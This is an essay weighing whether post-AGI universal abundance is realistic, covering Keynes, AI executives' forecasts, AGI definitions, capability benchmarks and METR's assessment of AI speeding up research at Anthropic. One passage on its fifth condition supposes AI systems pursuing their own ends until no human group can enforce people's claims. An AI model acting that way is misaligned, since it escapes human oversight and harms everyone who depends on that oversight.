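# Is universal abundance after artificial general intelligence realistic on current AI trends?

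## What universal abundance after AGI would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do. Some AI company leaders and some economists expect it to make goods and services so plentiful that everyone can live well with little or no work. Universal abundance here means that output per person is many times today's and everyone has a secure claim on enough of it to live well. This hope is about a century old, so its first version can now be checked against what happened.

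### From Keynes to the AI companies

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which works out at growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He reasoned that capital growing 2% a year would multiply roughly seven and a half times in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1% a year. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. He thought the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have could be satisfied, but the wish to be above their neighbours could not. Once those needs were met, he thought a fifteen-hour week would be enough, mainly to keep people from being restless.

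Average incomes in Britain and the United States have since grown by amounts within the range Keynes forecast, but the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to distribution, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Alternatively, people may have preferred more goods to more leisure, as Keynes's second kind of need would suggest. Either way, his list of what would set the pace (population, peace, science and saving) leaves out who owns the capital. He expected societies to discard their customs about the distribution of wealth after abundance came, not as a condition of it.

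The present versions give ownership more attention. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, expected software that can think and learn to take over more and more of the work people do. He looked mainly to falling prices, rather than higher incomes, to make a good life affordable. But he also expected power to move further from labour to capital, and wrote that most people would end up worse off unless policy adapted. He proposed taxing companies and land and distributing some of the proceeds. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where many of the benefits came unevenly and ordinary life changed as access spread.

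Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, is bolder about speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) suggested that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. He covers health, mental health, poverty, governance, and work and meaning, and says that fair distribution would take deliberate effort. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the earlier one as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, so the abundance he describes depends on managing them.

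Elon Musk makes the largest claim. In 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that people would have a "universal high income" instead of a basic one, though he also warned about genies that grant wishes (Fortune, 2023). A year later he described a "benign scenario" in which probably nobody has a job and nobody lacks goods or services, and he gave it a probability of about 80% (Fortune, 2024). At Davos in January 2026 he called robotics and AI "the path to abundance for all" (Fortune, 2026). In April he proposed that the US federal government pay the high income. He argued in a post that the payments would not cause inflation because AI and robots would increase output by far more than the money supply grew (Miami Herald, *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*). That holds only if the extra output exists by the time the money is paid out, so his argument assumes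 abundance without showing that it will arrive.

### Four definitions of AGI

The computer scientist Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the words "artificial general intelligence" to a colleague who needed a name for a field of study: machines that can do many different things, as opposed to playing only poker or only turning text into speech. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive. That turned the name of a field into the name of a thing, and nobody had defined the thing. Definitions in current use include these:

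- Legg's own "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can at least do the cognitive things people can typically do. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast, he proposed a two-stage test. The system first faces a large battery of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team gets a month or two, with full access to the system's internals, to find any ordinary cognitive task it still fails.

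- Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg among its authors, use median human level on *most* cognitive tasks. The level is about the same as in minimal AGI, but the word "most" forgives failures that Legg's test would not.

- OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording adds autonomy and makes paid work the measure. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) sets beside it press reports of a very different test, in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft: systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

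- The most demanding comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

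Forecast dates for AGI are hard to interpret without knowing how the forecaster defines it. Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, while the median expert on the institute's panel gives 2050 for the institute's version, assuming it arrives before 2100. Both could be right, because a system could match a typical person at everyday reasoning years before it beat nearly all tax lawyers, actuaries and film editors at an acceptable price. Legg says that when he questions people whose dates are far from his, he often finds that they define AGI differently, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from definitions and how much from real disagreement, since the two dates come from different people answering different questions.

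The definition of AGI is also contested. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Legg of moving the goalposts by settling for typical human performance on things humans typically do. In September 2026, Legg thought it premature to declare AGI achieved, despite claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that very powerful AI is possible but doubts that there is a discrete point at which AI becomes AGI. He sees a continuum instead.

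AGI that meets only the weaker definitions would not automatically bring abundance. Legg concedes that minimal AGI would not necessarily revolutionise the world, since the typical person is not going to invent the successor to quantum theory. Copying could make even middling ability matter. Engineers can duplicate a digital system and everything it has learned, run as many copies as the hardware allows and stop them when demand falls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends in hardware and algorithms hold. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They warn that more advanced systems might need much more computing power, which would reduce the saving. Price therefore matters as much as skill, because a machine that matches an accountant at a hundred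 times an accountant's wage adds almost nothing to output. Only the institute's definition, of the four, includes price.

### Five conditions

The prospect joins several claims that people often make in one breath. Universal abundance after AGI needs all of the following:

1. AI does most cognitive work, at a cost that makes it worth using.

2. Machines come to do most physical work too.

3. Total output multiplies.

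4. Everyone has a secure claim on enough of that output.

5. AI stays under human control.

The economy could keep growing even if the first condition, the arrival of AGI, is not met. Output has multiplied since 1930 without AGI and could keep growing at the same pace. Together with ordinary automation and public programmes, that growth could bring a kind of abundance, but it would come later and differ from what Altman or Musk describes.

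Cognitive work could also become cheap while physical work stays expensive. Legg made this point in 2024, saying that AGI might come soon in foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots) but that its practical deployment was "decades away". ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) gives his reasons, including that costs must fall and robotics must mature. A household could then get excellent legal and medical advice for very little money but still have to wait months for a plumber.

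Even if machines can do both kinds of work, output might not multiply, because production requires more than work. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, lists energy, land, minerals, computing infrastructure and ecological capacity among the things that would remain scarce after AGI, along with goods that are valued because other people don't have them. Machines can also take over a task from people without increasing output, in which case the only change is who receives the income.

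The fourth condition worries economists most, because most adults' claim on output is a wage. Kaushik Basu, a Cornell economist writing in Mint, accepts that AGI could raise global living standards to an unprecedented degree, but fears it could also deprive billions of people of their livelihoods. He doubts that a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person without a work or means test, would be enough. Because a tiny elite that controlled the systems could hold power over everyone else, he proposes limiting how much of the world's wealth any person or small group may hold. The condition specifies a "secure" claim because people could not rely on a payment that the owners of the machines could withdraw at will.

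Basu's elite would still be human, whereas the fifth condition concerns the case where no human group is in charge, either because AI systems pursue their own ends or because people have handed over so many decisions that they cannot take them back. Factories could then run at full capacity and people could have a legal right to a share of the output, but nobody would be able to enforce it. After a workshop on life after AGI, the computer scientist David Duvenaud said no one had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, 2025). This is one researcher's judgement of a young field and does not prove that no such path exists.

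The odds of meeting several conditions together fall faster than intuition suggests. As an illustration, if each of the five had an 80% chance, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five would be about 33%. Musk's 80% forecast for the whole outcome would require an average of nearly 96% confidence in each condition.

### How much growth, and how much sharing

Here, "many times today's output" means a tenfold rise in income per person, a figure chosen for convenience. Income that grows at a rate *g* each year takes ln(*m*) / ln(1 + *g*) years to multiply by *m*. The table applies this formula to the tenfold rise and to Keynes's fourfold and eightfold rises.

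| Growth in income per person, per year | Years to fourfold | Years to eightfold | Years to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | 105 | 116 |
| 3.5% | 40 | 60 | 67 |
| 5.3% | 27 | 40 | 45 |
| 30% | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Rich countries have grown at roughly 2% a year over the long run, and at that pace a tenfold rise in income takes longer than nearly anyone lives. At 5.3% a year, it takes one working life. Economists call growth of about 30% a year explosive, and a tenfold rise within a decade would require growth of that order. Amodei's compressed century would also require growth in this range if read as a claim about income. A century of 2% growth multiplies income about sevenfold, and achieving that in ten years takes growth of 22% a year, or 49% a year if done in five. But his claim was about science and society, and medical discoveries can advance much faster than incomes.

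Income per person is an imperfect measure of abundance. Ruan points out that the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero while its benefit is immense, so income statistics could understate the gain. They would understate it much less for housing, food and energy, which cannot be delivered digitally.

Sharing is the other route to a decent living for everyone, and it needs no new technology. In 2024, the world produced a little over $110 trillion of goods and services at market exchange rates and had about 8.1 billion people. Dividing that output equally would give each person nearly $14,000 a year. Money goes further in poor countries, so adjusting for local prices raises the figure to about $24,000, between the current averages of Brazil and China. That is far above the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, which is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year.

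Dividing world output equally would give each person about $24,000 a year, which would not make everyone rich. Output per person in the United States is about $85,000, so the average American would lose more than 70%. People could not spend all of the $24,000, because roughly a quarter of world output goes into new buildings and equipment and another part pays for public services. The calculation also assumes that people would keep producing as much as before, which is doubtful after such a drastic change. World output per person would have to rise to about three and a half times its present level for an equal share to match the current American figure. That would take about 64 years at 2% annual growth and under five at 30%.

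Growth without new redistribution would also help a great deal if everyone kept the same share of total income. Someone living on $3 a day would have $30 after a tenfold rise. But people who live on wages are not guaranteed to keep their share once machines do the work. If a person's share fell by nine-tenths while output rose tenfold, their income would not change.

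## Tests of what current AI systems can do

Tests can partly show whether AI can do most cognitive work affordably, which is the first condition for abundance. Current systems do extremely well on tasks with a clear goal and a result that a computer can check. They do less well on work where someone has to judge the result, and researchers have fewer good measurements of such work.

### Task length as a measure of ability

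The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is useful for only a few years, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. METR wanted one scale for both weak and strong models, so it chose the time a task takes a human.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and a program scored each attempt as a success or a failure. The tasks came from three collections to cover a wide range of difficulty. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one collection has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and another has problems on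 which most human experts can make progress given a full eight hours.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model, relating its chance of success *P* to the time *t* that a task takes a person:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model itself may need only a fraction of that time.

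| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | released December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon still doubled nearly eight times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

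The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR first estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year. For models released since 2024, its January table gave 89 days, or about seventeenfold growth a year. Later estimates are longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave four months, or about eightfold growth a year.

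A likely cause of the faster growth is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. It works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing spending and companies can no longer expand it as quickly.

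### Why the newest horizons are uncertain

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and it is running out of tasks that models can't do. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the enlarged suite was nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

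Opus 4.6 was already hard to measure, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of successful human attempts at a task and treats the average as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without that assumption. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every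 variation. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but this possible bias remains untested.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If so, progress from GPT-4 to o1 was less impressive than it looks on METR's chart, and progress since then has been more impressive than it looks.

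The choice of a 50% success rate matters more for anyone who wants to use these systems. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that unreliability has long been the main problem with generative AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for 50% success (the figure before METR's correction) but only one hour for 80%. Those two points determine the curve, with *b* at about 0.53, and extending it to 95% success gives a horizon of about three minutes. A handful of faulty tasks could badly distort this extrapolation, but it suggests that AI systems may be dependable only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizons.

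If the trend is exponential, the 80% horizon would also rise, perhaps a year or so behind the 50% horizon. A fourteenfold gap is a little under four doublings, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. However, commenters on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noticed that the 80% figures had recently grown more slowly than the 50% figures, after years of growing at about the same rate. Some suspected that the 50% estimates were noisy, and reported that METR staff suspected this too.

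METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who graded them considered none useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

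### A composite score

METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks, so a broader measure is a useful check. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (37 in spring 2026, by Todd's count) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, with an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and other models placed relative to it.

On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8, o1 142.3 and GPT-5 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a rate of about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The ECI therefore shows one acceleration, in 2024, and then a steady pace, without the slowdown that some people expected for 2026.

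Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Todd reads it as showing that Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two. His best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and more work by agents (AI systems that take many steps on their own), but he also thought the jump might come from an unusually large training run. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are hard to verify. A composite of benchmarks can't show whether it has, because nearly all benchmarks consist of easily verified tasks.

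### Two abstract tests that models quickly mastered

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems with definite answers. The hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When it opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different sets because Epoch AI issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors on that scale can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%, though they do make small differences between models meaningless.

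ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well a system learns in an unfamiliar setting. The system enters a small interactive environment without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments. At the test's release in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

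On the same day, the foundation also recorded a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The 62.7% score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the foundation uses that score for comparisons. The 99.9% score came from a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long session. A customer who buys the whole product would care about the higher score. Neither score shows that the model is AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that.

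Both tests were meant to stay difficult, and their makers targeted abilities that models lacked. In each case, models had most of those abilities within 14 months. An argument that AGI is distant because models fail a particular test will probably be out of date soon.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The evidence from mathematics is no longer limited to tests. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture, about the zeros of a function closely related to the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Alpöge worked on it with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. He chose the general direction, but by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he does not yet understand all the arguments.

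Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A proof can pass this check and still not prove the intended theorem if its author misstated the theorem or slipped in an assumption. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the people checking the proof compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the statement matched the original hypothesis and found no additional unproven assumptions. They also ran several independently written proof checkers, in case one had a bug. The day after the announcement, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement of "full confidence" in the proof. Michael Rubinstein of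 the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

That certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version, which concerns a wider family of functions. According to HeadTopics' Japanese report on the proof (2026), a reviewer named Sutherland checked five statements, some of them related to the generalised version, and they passed too.

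The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, which may make it possible for people to follow. Mowshowitz also mentions an Anthropic proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, along with new results from Google. The certification of the Riemann proof does not cover any of these other results.

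This is strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. It is weaker evidence about cognitive work in general, because formal mathematics suits these systems better than almost any other field. Lean rejects a wrong step immediately, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts for every good one and lose only computing time. Hospitals and law firms have no comparable way to check work.

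### Tests built from paid and open-ended work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, tests AI on tasks drawn from paid work in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported win-or-tie rates of 71% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 the following March.

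*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields including architecture, animation, video, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer about 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. This result dates from October 2025, before any of the models that did well on FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-3 came out, so it is a poor guide to what current agents would score.

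The two tests came out within about a month of each other, so progress in AI cannot explain the gap between 48% and 2.5%. They tested different kinds of work. A GDPval task supplies the relevant context and usually calls for a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, all of which language models produce well. A freelance project may need several kinds of software and a set of files that fit together, and one broken file can ruin it. "Economically valuable work" includes both kinds, so a forecast that AI will soon do most of it depends heavily on the proportion of each.

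Research is even harder to specify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers could not be found online. The researchers who had written those papers judged the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the judges rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have been strict because they had done the same work themselves. Still, METR found the same pattern with the evaluations its staff rejected. The systems could carry out a plan but were much worse at producing something an expert would want.

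METR has also tried to compare what AI and human progress cost on open-ended work. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent roughly $2,500 on each further 1% of speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models each got up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no verified gains, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. This measure is more relevant to abundance than a success rate because it includes cost. By this measure,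 the newer models were just becoming competitive with people.

### Scoring models against a definition of AGI

None of these tests measures AGI as a whole. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scored models on ten equally weighted abilities. The abilities came from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

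GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. It scored zero for storing new long-term memories, as did GPT-4. A person in a new job learns names, habits and unwritten rules within weeks and keeps them, whereas the models could only reread whatever fitted into their current session. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers can hide this gap by letting a model take in enormous amounts of text at once, but that this is expensive and does not replace learning. GPT-5 also lost more than half the points for speed, visual processing and retrieving stored knowledge without making things up.

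The total is easy to misread, and the list of components will probably stay useful for longer. A system that scores 90% could still have no long-term memory, and no evidence shows that the components should be weighted equally. Human intelligence tests also leave out abilities that every healthy adult has, because these don't distinguish one person from another, but a machine may lack them. The 57% is also the score of GPT-5, a model from August 2025 whose ECI score was 17 points below GPT-6 Astra's. Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with features that helped it keep track of a long session, which is close to the weakness that the scoring revealed in GPT-5.

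### From tasks to jobs

A high score on well-specified tasks shows that a system can do tasks somebody has already specified, but in most jobs specifying them is a large part of the work. Lee notes that real tasks connect to other tasks and involve other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences between the benchmark and real work that METR itself acknowledges: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That goes too far, because programmers spend part of their day on tasks like METR's, and a model that could do none of them would be no threat to anybody's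 job.

The value of a given success rate depends largely on how long the work takes to check. If a task takes a person *T* hours, an AI system succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *v* hours, then using the AI and redoing its failures by hand takes *v* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average. This saves time only if *v* is less than *pT*. For an eight-hour task and a 50% success rate, checking must take under four hours. A programmer with good automatic tests may need ten minutes, but someone checking a legal opinion may have to redo most of the research, in which case the AI saves no time. The same model can therefore have a large effect on one occupation and little effect on another, even if it completes equally long tasks in both.

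Longer horizons might eventually remove the problem. Todd reports that many people expect the trend to accelerate, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One of his readers objected that a junior developer who can deliver a multi-week feature can't necessarily run a project lasting years. That is a good example, but junior developers usually do gain this ability with experience. For AI, this may depend on whether models acquire the lasting memory they lacked when Hendrycks and colleagues scored them.

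Tests can also understate what AI will do. Employers can reorganise work to suit the machines, for example by dividing a project into pieces that a computer can check, much as factories rearranged their floors for electric motors. Benchmarks built from today's jobs would not capture the effect of such changes. The best evidence on whole jobs will come from workplaces, and the early figures are lower than benchmark results would lead one to expect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours. Tasks of that length are well within the time horizons METR had measured in the spring.

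## How far AI is speeding up AI research, and the forecasts built on it

A trend in test scores predicts future progress only if research continues at about the same pace. If AI speeds up AI research, past trends understate future progress. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the historical pace. If the pace has doubled and stays there, AGI is five years away, or a little over two if the pace also keeps doubling every year. People call this compounding recursive self-improvement, because AI systems develop better AI systems, which then speed up the next round of research.

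Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Public test scores can show that progress has sped up but not why. In November 2026, METR published the results of a long examination of one company's records, which led a well-known group of forecasters to move its forecast dates sharply earlier.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people full time, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models and records of training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and spending on AI agents, and they held about 15 interviews. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took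 no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's composite score. Its findings, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, show that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this result, interviews and other records, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

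The estimate also depends on METR's method. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The most recent part of the acceleration therefore comes from models that the public cannot test.

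METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. It added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed out that Mythos Preview's jump in the spring might be temporary if an unusually large training run caused it. METR, which had access to the compute records, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have progressed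 that year without AI.

AI contributed mostly as an assistant. METR found that it could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive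 and could help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

Outsiders therefore have to take the central estimate largely on trust. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion.

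### How the companies measure AI-led research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. These estimates warrant caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Two data points fit many different forecasts. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches 90% around the start of February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But an AI that leads a task under supervision has not replaced its supervisor, and the work people keep longest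 may be the most important.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code per day to the company's products and tools as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times the code would increase research output, given that coding is only part of a researcher's job. As an illustration, if research output depended equally on code and on everything else, and everything else stayed the same, eight times the code would give √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under every model he tried, provided that new code is as good and as concise as the old. That assumption matters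 a great deal, because an AI that writes three lines where an engineer would have written one inflates the count. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

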